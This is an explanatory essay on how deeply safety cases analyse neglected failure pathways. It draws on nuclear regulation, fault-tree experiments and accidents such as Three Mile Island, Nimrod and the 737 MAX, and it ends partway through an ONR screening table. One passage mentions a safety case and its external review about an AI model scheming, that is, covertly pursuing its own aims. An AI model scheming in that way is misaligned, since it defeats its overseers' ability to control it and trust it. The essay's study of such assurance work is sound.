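# Depth of Analysis for Neglected Failure Pathways in Safety Cases

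## Safety cases, failure pathways and depth of analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases in 1965 for the nuclear industry, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, people who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also taken an interest in them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

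Any system that needs a safety case can fail in many ways, and engineers don't analyse them all equally. They may have spent twenty years on one chain of events and an afternoon on another. A short entry in the safety case can mean either that an afternoon was enough or that nobody came back to that chain.

### Who writes a safety case, and who checks it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer, whose system creates the danger, writes the safety case. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator then uses it to decide whether to build, license or release the system. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The developer bears the burden of proof because everyone assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

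In Britain, a nuclear operator needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and a condition of the licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Under ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the operator owns the safety case, cannot delegate its responsibility for safety, and should write the document so that others can review it independently. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the final text is due in December 2026.

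Deeper analysis should not simply mean more paperwork. In June 2026, ONR replaced its guidance on safety cases with a simpler guide. It explained in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted documents operators actually use, because too many had existed mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Little empirical evidence exists on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

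### Claims, arguments and evidence

A reader should be able to trace a safety case from its claims, through its arguments, to its evidence. ONR explained these three terms in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which it has since replaced. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, for example that nuclear fuel will retain its fission products during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence consists of the facts that support the claim, such as test results and operating records. The argument explains why those facts are enough, and on what assumptions. ONR adds that a key claim usually needs several lines of evidence of different types.

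In a hypothetical example, a chemical works keeps 200 cubic metres of a toxic liquid in a steel tank. Insulation covers the outside of the tank, and a low wall around it, called a bund, catches spills. The site's engineers have worried about overfilling for twenty years, but nobody has studied the hidden corrosion caused by rainwater that has been getting in behind the insulation.

The engineers claim that overfilling will spill liquid about once in ten thousand years. They argue that a spill needs three failures at once. The level gauge sticks during a delivery about once in ten years, the high-level alarm fails to sound one time in a hundred, and the worker supervising the delivery fails to notice one time in ten. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 spills a year. Maintenance logs, alarm tests and observations of deliveries support these numbers.

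### From hazard to residual doubt

Feakins and colleagues use an international safety standard's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. The toxic liquid here is the same hazard whether it comes over the rim or through the floor. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

The initiating fault is the first failure or event in the chain, in this case the stuck gauge. The failure pathway is the chain from that fault to a harm: the gauge sticks, the pump keeps running, the alarm doesn't sound, the worker doesn't notice, liquid overflows and the vapour reaches someone. ONR's nearest term is "fault sequence", and AI developers often say "risk pathway".

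Corrosion fits these definitions less neatly. If the thinned wall splits when nothing else has gone wrong, the split is an initiating fault and begins a new pathway. But corrosion could also make a hole in the tank's emergency overflow pipe, which carries nothing until the tank is too full. ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026) excludes from "initiating fault" any existing hidden failure that comes to light only when a safety measure has to work. The holed pipe is therefore not an initiating fault, though it turns an overfill that the site could have contained into a spill. Even a very careful engineer who searches for pathways by listing initiating faults could leave it out.

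Even experts find such lists hard to write. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that writing good safety requirements is extremely difficult and that hazard analysis, the search for circumstances that could lead to harm, is harder still.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Suppose an engineer from another site opens the gauge housing and finds that the gauge and the alarm both take their reading from the same float. When the float sticks, the alarm cannot sound. The tests had measured the alarm on its own, with a float that moved, and the multiplication treated two linked failures as independent. The corrected calculation is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one spill a century, a hundred times the original estimate. *Defeater Cards* (2026) contrasts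 defeaters, which concern the safety argument, with fault tree analysis, a method for working out which events can contribute to a hazard in a system such as the tank.

The corrosion counts against the claim that the tank as a whole is safe, because that claim assumes the engineers have listed every pathway that matters. The narrower claim about overfilling could still be true. A Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, drew a similar objection. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers object first that the headline claim, that the model could not cause severe harm, is broader than an argument about one mechanism in one setting can support.

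Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers either to refute each defeater or to accept it openly as a residual risk before they call the safety case finished. Two separate sensors would refute the objection about the float. Whether the new alarm will still work in fifteen years may remain a matter of judgement. Doubt about a safety claim that remains after the analysis is done is called residual doubt. It can concern the logic, the evidence, or a step of reasoning that is valid on paper but unsound in the setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds doubt about the world outside the safety case, as when the works changes supplier and the new tankers pump faster than anyone assumed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists one defeater that neither more evidence nor better argument can settle, namely that continued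 use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways.

Some engineers express confidence in an argument as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, a measure that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes. The overfilling argument might score 11 out of 12, but the corrosion pathway would score 0 out of 0 because there is no analysis to challenge. A manager who scans the safety case for open objections will find none about corrosion.

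### The five parts of depth

Depth of analysis is how far engineers have analysed a pathway. Its five parts are finding the pathway, tracing its steps, estimating its frequency, estimating its consequence, and having someone independent challenge the result. Most of this is ordinary nuclear practice. In its 2022 guide, ONR asked operators to identify faults and fault sequences systematically and summarise them in a fault schedule. This is a table that gives each initiating event, its frequency, its consequences if nothing stops it, and the measures meant to stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires independent verification.

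On the tank, the two pathways compare like this before the outside engineer's visit:

| Part of depth | Overfilling | Hidden corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pathway | Engineers reviewed every step of a delivery | A fitter mentioned damp insulation once |
| Tracing its steps | Complete, from stuck gauge to vapour at the fence | Stops at "the steel gets thinner" |
| Estimating its frequency | Three rates from site records, multiplied | No figure |
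| Estimating its consequence | Detailed model of a small spill | Detailed model of losing the full contents, from the emergency plan |
| Independent challenge | None; the same team signed every revision | None |

Corrosion, the neglected pathway, has therefore been analysed in depth only for its consequences. The site's emergency planners once modelled the loss of all 200 cubic metres without asking what might cause it, so their model also applies to corrosion. The consequences are also worse than for overfilling. Under ONR's definition of unmitigated consequences, analysts must assume that every safety measure fails, but they may still count on passive features such as walls and pipes unless the fault affects them. An overfill leaves the tank wall standing, so only the surplus escapes, whereas corrosion attacks the wall and could release the full contents.

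The overfilling study looks thorough, but it contained an error of a factor of a hundred. Although overfilling was the best-studied pathway on the site, the error survived for twenty years because nobody outside the team tested the study. The number of years spent studying a pathway is a poor measure of depth if the same people do all the analysis.

The parts also depend on one another, since a pathway that nobody finds receives none of the later analysis. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to the stage where engineers check that those requirements cover the hazards, and sometimes to the hazard analysis before it. Aviation has unusually long experience and good data, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that later rigour cannot make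 up for a poor search for pathways.

Deeper analysis does not always give a reassuring result. Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case should judge both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An aircraft maker might put the probability of a critical failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, so it expects to be wrong one time in twenty. Further analysis can raise the confidence without changing the estimated failure rate. In the tank example, it overturned the estimate for overfilling. The engineers have no estimate for corrosion, so they cannot yet judge how confident to be in one.

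### What "neglected" means

A neglected pathway is a failure pathway that has had little analysis for reasons other than a justified finding that its risk is low. Being neglected is different from being rare, mild, unfamiliar or hard to measure, though they are easy to confuse.

Engineers work very hard to make catastrophic failure of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel rare, but this failure is hardly neglected. Bloomfield and Rushby give it as a case where engineers may combine deterministic, analytical and probabilistic reasoning to argue that the failure is not credible.

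One example of a mild failure pathway is a tank gasket that drips a few millilitres a month into the bund. An engineer checks the quantity, writes two lines and closes the file. The analysis is shallow, but she can explain why two lines are enough. Her reason could stop being valid, since minor risks can become intolerable when they recur on a vast scale.

Scheming by an AI model has no close counterpart in older safety engineering, but researchers have analyzed it a good deal. Feakins and colleagues find that work on AI safety cases concentrates on catastrophic misalignment of this sort.

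Some failure pathways remain unquantified even though people have tried to measure them. For example, engineers sometimes have separate teams build two versions of a critical program so that one can take over if the other fails, but both may fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that the second version improves reliability, but find it very difficult to say by how much.

Neglect can occur without any of these properties. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A broken sensor is an ordinary event that engineers understand and can count. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody had dealt with its likelihood or its hazards.

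The tank's corrosion is a neglected pathway, like the sensor. It may turn out to be a harmless film of rust, but it would still have been neglected, because the term describes how thoroughly the pathway was analysed rather than the condition of the steel. The definition also covers pathways that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish these true unknowns from known threats that people consider incredible or have "ignored for some reason". Engineers can choose to analyse an ignored threat more deeply at any time, but they can only search more thoroughly for an unknown one.

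Suppose the chemical works can pay for one more study this year. It could commission another review of overfilling, or strip the insulation and inspect the wall. Does a little-studied pathway deserve the same depth of analysis as a well-studied one, and who decides? Equal depth may conflict with ONR's graded approach, which ties the rigour of a safety demonstration to the risk or hazard. "The same depth" could also mean either the same hours of work or the same doubt left at the end. In its 2022 guide, ONR left the level of detail to the operator, while ONR inspectors judged whether the result was adequate. In frontier AI, Feakins and colleagues find it unclear even which hazardous events belong in a safety case.

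## How failure pathways come to be neglected

The engineers at the chemical works left corrosion under the insulation off their list without ever deciding to ignore it. A list with a missing item looks much like a complete one. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) measured how well people notice such a gap, using the familiar example of a car that fails to start.

### A car that won't start

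A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes on branches below. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that used fault trees for a car that won't start. A group of 93 college students saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting system, ignition or mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel system or engine branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student then divided 100 failed starts among the branches shown.

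Students who saw a full fault tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and about 8 to "all other problems". Other students saw the tree without those three branches. Removing the branches doesn't make those failures less common, so these students should have attributed about 47 failures to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.

| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave |
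|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches still shown. For example, the number of failures attributed to the battery rose from 26 in 100 to 43.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing from the tree. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the cut one, so the difference may not mean much. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, found a similar pattern. People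 who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

In a second experiment, people who saw a cut tree also judged a failed start less likely overall. This lower estimate matters more for a safety case than the misplaced blame, because engineers who have forgotten corrosion will tend to understate the risk from the tank as a whole. Adding an allowance for "other causes" may not help much, because they will choose its size while looking at the same incomplete list.

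The usual explanation is availability, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains treat the floods they have recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested availability against two rival explanations for the fault-tree result and found it to be a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs on made the problem worse.

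The experiment has limits. The figure of 47 comes from other students' answers, not garage records, so it can be used to check whether people are consistent, but not why cars fail. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. A detailed tree may therefore exaggerate whatever it shows in detail, and some of the fall in the estimates may have corrected that exaggeration. The participants also had only a sheet of paper and a few questions, whereas a safety engineer has colleagues, site records and methods for finding hazards.

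### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, the ASSURANCE project, partly funded by the European Commission, tested professional analysts by having seven teams separately analyse the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for trucks. The teams, which included Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, had the same documents and one visit to the site. An earlier European exercise with 11 teams had also produced very large differences, but its organisers could not analyse the causes in enough detail (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*).

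No two teams searched for hazards in exactly the same way. Some started with a release of ammonia and worked back to its causes. Others asked how each device could fail and worked forward, or divided the site into areas and went through checklists based on past accidents. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that every team found the most severe scenarios, but each also found some that others did not. The project then set 11 scenarios, all from one team's list, for every team to calculate. The numerical comparison below therefore covers only pathways that someone had already found and everyone had agreed to study.

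The teams also had to decide which scenarios to drop. Most discarded everything in the lowest class of consequence, however often it might happen, and then the rarest events in the class above. They kept very unlikely events if the consequences were bad enough. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it relies on classifying each scenario correctly before anyone has studied it closely. The teams did not agree on what "catastrophic" or "likely" meant.

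The teams' estimates of frequency differed greatly. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, they ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a factor of 20,000. Much of the difference came from misunderstandings. For example, one team had counted ten metres of pipe and others about 900. When all the teams assumed ten metres and the same hours of use, the factor fell to six.

Other gaps between the teams' estimates remained. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the spread as basically one or two orders of magnitude, with one exception, but in their summary of results the highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest for four of the 11 scenarios. The widest gap, a factor of 14,000, was for the arm that connects a delivery truck to the storage tanks. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 500 years, and another about once in seven million years.

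The team with the high figure had split the event into four causes. The arm could break, the truck could move during unloading, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. Published failure data covered only the broken arm, so the analysts had to guess the other three rates, and those guesses made up most of the total.

Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be. At ten deliveries a year, it means one failure in about 5,000 deliveries. But the lowest estimate means one in 67 million, which is hard to believe for a job in which people connect trucks to pipes. Analysts who include only the causes with good data may leave out the most likely ones. Nobody had a real failure rate for this arm, so the benchmark can't show which figure was closer to the truth.

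The choice of method also affected which pathways looked important. Six teams estimated probabilities, and although their numbers differed, they largely agreed on the ranking and all put a burst truck tank last. The remaining team counted how many independent failures each accident would need, and ranked the same event among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that this method doesn't account for how strong each safety barrier is. A site with time to study only the top few scenarios would look closely at truck tanks if it counted failures, but hardly at all if it estimated probabilities.

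The teams' estimates of consequences varied less than their estimates of frequencies, but still varied a great deal. For a pressurised tank bursting in still night air, one team estimated that the chance of death fell to 1% at 570 metres, and another at 3,800 metres. For the big refrigerated tank, the teams assumed different accidents. Some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole contents escaped instantly, with nothing to hold them back. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid. One assumed that part of the roof failed.

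Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the calculated risk depends most on how the scenario is defined, and much less on differences in the search for hazards. They warn against applying this conclusion to accident prevention, because search methods differ greatly in their ability to find hazards and ways to prevent them. The project excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so its results give little idea of how well the teams would have traced pathways involving poor training or bad management.

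Analysts also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an older European reliability exercise in which each team's error range was clearly narrower than the spread between the teams. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of including the right height, but none of the seven ranges included it. A safety case usually comes from one team, so its readers can't compare its estimate and error range with another team's.

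### Three Mile Island

The psychologists removed the branches themselves in the laboratory, but in industry it is engineers and regulators who omit branches or stop developing them too early. Accident investigators can sometimes find out why.

Before 1979, American reactor regulation centred on a sudden break in one of the largest cooling-water pipes. The reasoning was that emergency systems able to cope with the largest leak could also cope with a smaller one. This is a bounding analysis, which covers a group of pathways by studying one that is at least as bad as any of them.

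On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also believed, from another instrument, that the reactor system was filling with water. They had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

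The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the concentration on large breaks. It concluded that in a large break, the equipment has to act within seconds and does so automatically, whereas a small leak develops slowly and gives people time to misread it. The bounding analysis had covered the loss of water but not what confused operators might do about it. Slovic and colleagues use the accident as an example of experts failing to consider how human errors can affect a technical system.

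Small leaks were already known. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated that the smallest class of pipe break would occur about once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the largest about once in 10,000. It found that small breaks contributed more than large ones to the chance of a core melting. Kemeny's commission noted that American reactors had already run for more than 400 reactor-years, long enough, on the study's figures, to expect an accident like this one.

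In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power, and they stopped the leak in time to prevent damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but no new instructions had gone out when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

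Somebody had therefore found the pathway and estimated its frequency. But nobody had properly studied the steps in between, especially those in the control room, and nobody had the job of acting on the estimate. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect what the Reactor Safety Study had found about small breaks and human error. The group was also certain that the study had understated its error bands, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the study's overall risk figures.

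Doubts about the totals may have made it easier to set the ranking aside too. The ammonia benchmark suggests this would have been a mistake, since its teams agreed far more closely on the order of the scenarios than on the numbers. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) dates the nuclear industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment, the study's method, to the years after the accident.

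### Nimrod XV230

Unlike Three Mile Island, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case in the British sense. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct in a bay close to the fuselage.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, traced the danger to three design decisions. Designers fitted a hot-air duct in the 1960s. Around 1979, engineers connected it to an extra air-conditioning unit, which kept it hot for more of each flight, and in the 1980s they added in-flight refuelling equipment. Each change made some sense by itself, but together they brought fuel close to something that could ignite it. Slovic and colleagues describe a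 similar case in the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

The best chance to notice the combination was the safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". For many of these, it recommended only further work. It presented the task to the ministry as complete without disclosing these proportions. The ministry's project team accepted the work without proper scrutiny, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the decision without having read the reports.

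The Nimrod safety case covered the bay where the fire started, but it rated a fuel leak there as improbable. Across the fleet, Nimrods were leaking fuel about 40 times a year. The air force already had the maintenance records needed to correct the rating.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this have little reason to finish a hazard log, and they come to treat it as paperwork. The owners of the chemical works could say the same of their tank, which has stood for decades without leaking. A long record without accidents is weak evidence against a pathway that grows more likely with age or that needs an unusual combination of events.

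Unlike the missing corrosion entry at the chemical works, the gaps in the Nimrod safety case were visible to anyone who read the documents. The reviewers could have asked about them but did not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had considered what would happen if the MCAS software moved the tail when it shouldn't, so Bloomfield and Rushby's remark that nobody had dealt with the likelihood or hazards of a faulty sensor needs some refinement. The problems began with Boeing's conclusion about what would happen.

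Indonesia's transport safety committee explains in its final report on the Lion Air crash (2019) that Boeing rated the event's effect in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on aviation regulators' scale. The rules required a fault tree and a detailed study of component failures only for effects in the two highest classes. Boeing therefore did not have to trace the event back to its causes, and a design that relied on one sensor at a time was acceptable.

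Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A real sensor failure also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew had to deal with these while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

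A fault tree would have traced the movement of the tail down to the sensor. Anyone who then asked what else used the sensor's data would have found the other warnings, and might have doubted that pilots could respond in a few seconds. But the early severity rating meant that nobody had to draw the tree, even though drawing it could have shown that the rating was wrong.

After making that judgement, Boeing also extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016 and increased the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the rating remained "major".

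Individual Boeing employees had touched on the two weakest points in the analysis, the pilots' reaction time and the reliance on a single sensor. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Neither observation led Boeing to reopen the rating.

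### Reading the accident record

These cases can't establish that neglected pathways are unusually dangerous, partly because the cases are included as examples of neglect.

To learn whether neglect makes a failure pathway more dangerous, someone would have to count the pathways that safety cases analysed only thinly but that never caused an accident, and accident investigators have no reason to look for those. Suppose an industry has 1,000 failure pathways, of which engineers have studied 100 closely and 900 barely at all. Over some decades it has ten accidents, nine from little-studied pathways and one from a well-studied one. An inquiry into the accidents would find neglect in nine of them, even though one pathway in a hundred caused an accident in both groups, which means the little-studied pathways were no more dangerous than the others.

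The accident record can also hide what analysis achieves. No American reactor has suffered the large pipe break that regulators studied thoroughly. Their study may have led to better pipes and inspections, or such breaks may always have been very unlikely. If close analysis does prevent accidents, well-studied pathways will drop out of the record, and neglected ones will account for a larger share of the remaining accidents.

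Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for a new dam. This rate is better evidence of neglect than an account of any one collapse because it covers the dams that held as well as those that failed. It does not show how many of the failures a calculation would have prevented.

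Hindsight is a separate difficulty. In a 1975 experiment, Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Accident investigators always know the outcome, so the email about a single sensor looks decisive now, but in 2015 it was one of a great many questions engineers were asking about a new aircraft. Judgments about the AI incidents of 2026 need the same caution.

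Documents written before an accident are a partial remedy for hindsight, which cannot have altered them. The Reactor Safety Study ranked small breaks above large ones four years before Three Mile Island, and BAE Systems had counted the Nimrod's open hazards before the fire. But hindsight can still influence which documents investigators pick out, since there may have been many more warnings that didn't come true. These records are good evidence that people left known gaps in the analysis, but weaker evidence that a reasonable engineer would have chosen to close those gaps before all the others.

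A failure pathway can be neglected even when engineers know about it, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and its crew of seven died. Engineers had spent years studying the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint. They had seen damage after a flight in 1981, and in 1985 the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, set up a task force on the problem. On the evening before the launch, its engineers argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

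Few pathways on the shuttle can have received more hours of work than O-ring failure, but the analysis was incomplete. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry that reported in June 1986, the people discussing the launch had compared temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage. Damage had occurred on both cool and warm days, so temperature didn't seem to matter. When the flights without damage are included, it does seem to matter. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than for any earlier flight.

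The engineers and managers tried to learn about failure by looking only at failures. Anyone who judges neglect from a list of accidents makes the same mistake.

Challenger shows that an organization can give a failure pathway years of attention without producing a sound estimate of its risk, and can make a bad decision despite a sound objection. A defender of deeper analysis could reply that the O-rings had never been analysed in depth, because nobody had properly estimated how often they would fail in the cold. This is partly right, since NASA had chosen to rely on studies of component failures and other qualitative methods, and its use of probabilistic risk assessment began to grow only after the accident. But depth has five parts, and after any accident an investigator can probably find one that somebody did badly. If that is enough to call a pathway neglected, every accident will seem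 to confirm that neglected pathways cause accidents.

A fairer test would define the measure of depth first. Researchers would score every pathway in a large set of safety cases, wait, and then record which ones led to harm. This would be slow, because severe accidents are rare, and companies would have to share their files. The owners of the ammonia store let seven teams study it only on condition that the plant stayed anonymous.

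## How regulators decide how deep an analysis must go

Someone at the chemical works has to decide whether to spend an afternoon or a year analysing damp insulation. In Britain's nuclear industry, the Safety Assessment Principles give guidance on such decisions, and ONR's inspectors use them to judge operators' safety cases. The current edition dates from 2014, with small corrections in 2020. ONR (2025) began a review in September 2025 and hoped to publish a new edition in the summer of 2026, but by July it had only a draft for consultation. The final text was due in December 2026 and had not appeared by 4 December. Unless otherwise stated, the numbers below come from the draft and could still change.

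### The graded approach

In the draft, ONR says that the demonstration of safety should be proportionate to the nuclear safety risk, which is known as the graded approach. A higher risk calls for a more rigorous and comprehensive demonstration. ONR makes an exception where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, and there the rigour depends on the size of the hazard instead.

The exception matters a great deal for neglected pathways. The hazard at the chemical works is easy to establish, since the tank holds 200 cubic metres of toxic liquid. The risk from corrosion also depends on how likely the wall is to split, which nobody has estimated. If risk alone determined the depth of analysis, the engineers would need that estimate before they could decide how deeply to analyse the corrosion, and they might treat the missing estimate as zero. Under the exception, they base the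 depth on the 200 cubic metres until someone knows more about the wall.

The 2014 edition relied more on hazard from the start. In it, ONR told inspectors that a higher hazard calls for a more rigorous analysis. If an operator could not show that a radiological hazard was absent, it was to assume one of an appropriate size and justify the choice. The draft puts risk first and treats hazard as the exception. This may make little difference to a careful operator, but the exception helps only if the operator recognises that its knowledge is uncertain. The people who thought the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years would probably not have recognised this.

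### ALARP

The principles rest on a legal duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so employers must still take precautions that cost slightly more than they are worth.

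The operator starts with established good practice. ONR explains in the 2014 edition that meeting recognised standards is often enough, because the people who wrote them already weighed costs against risks. Where the standards don't fit, the operator has to keep adding safety measures until it can show that the next one would be grossly disproportionate.

British regulators also use two rough boundaries for the yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these boundaries, people may tolerate the risk if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The ALARP duty still applies below the lower boundary, but inspectors normally stop pressing for further reductions there.

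ALARP is a duty to reduce risk, and an operator could meet it with very little analysis by replacing the tank. But an operator who hasn't traced a pathway can't tell which precautions would interrupt it or what they would be worth. So in most cases the law makes analysis necessary without specifying how much.

### Two faults in a storage pond

A hypothetical example, with invented frequencies and doses, shows how the steps fit together. An operator keeps used nuclear fuel in a pond, under several metres of water that cools the fuel and shields the workers.

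The frequent fault happens about once in 20 years, when a hoist lifts a piece of fuel too close to the surface. If nothing stops the hoist, a worker at the edge receives a radiation dose of 60 millisieverts (mSv), while people outside the site receive almost nothing. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources.

In the rare fault, a crane's rope breaks, and a 50-tonne transport flask falls into the pond and cracks the floor. The operator's engineers expect this about once in 250,000 years. If every safety measure then fails, the water drains away, the fuel overheats, and a person outside the fence receives 400 mSv.

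ONR expects the operator first to identify every initiating fault that could give someone a significant dose. The search should be systematic and comprehensive, and cover human error, outside events such as floods, and every operating state, including shutdown. In the draft, the threshold for a significant dose is 0.5 mSv for a person on the site and 0.1 mSv for a person off it. In the 2014 edition, these thresholds were 0.1 and 0.01 mSv.

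Both faults easily qualify. This step has no frequency limit, so the operator must list the dropped flask even if everyone on the site thinks it will never happen, though it may study such an unlikely fault only briefly. For neglected pathways, the requirement to list unlikely faults is probably the most useful rule in the document and also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector would have to notice that a fault is missing from the list.

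### Screening and the design basis

Screening removes a pathway from further analysis because its frequency or its consequence is low enough. The operator uses it to decide which faults belong in the "design basis", the set of faults that the plant must be able to withstand by design. A fault in the plant itself may stay out if its best-estimate frequency is below about once in 100,000 years. It may also stay out if its unmitigated consequences, the doses people would receive if the safety measures didn't work, fall within the limits of a scale that ONR calls Risk Indicator 4:

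| How often the fault begins | Limit for a person on site | Limit for a person off site |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

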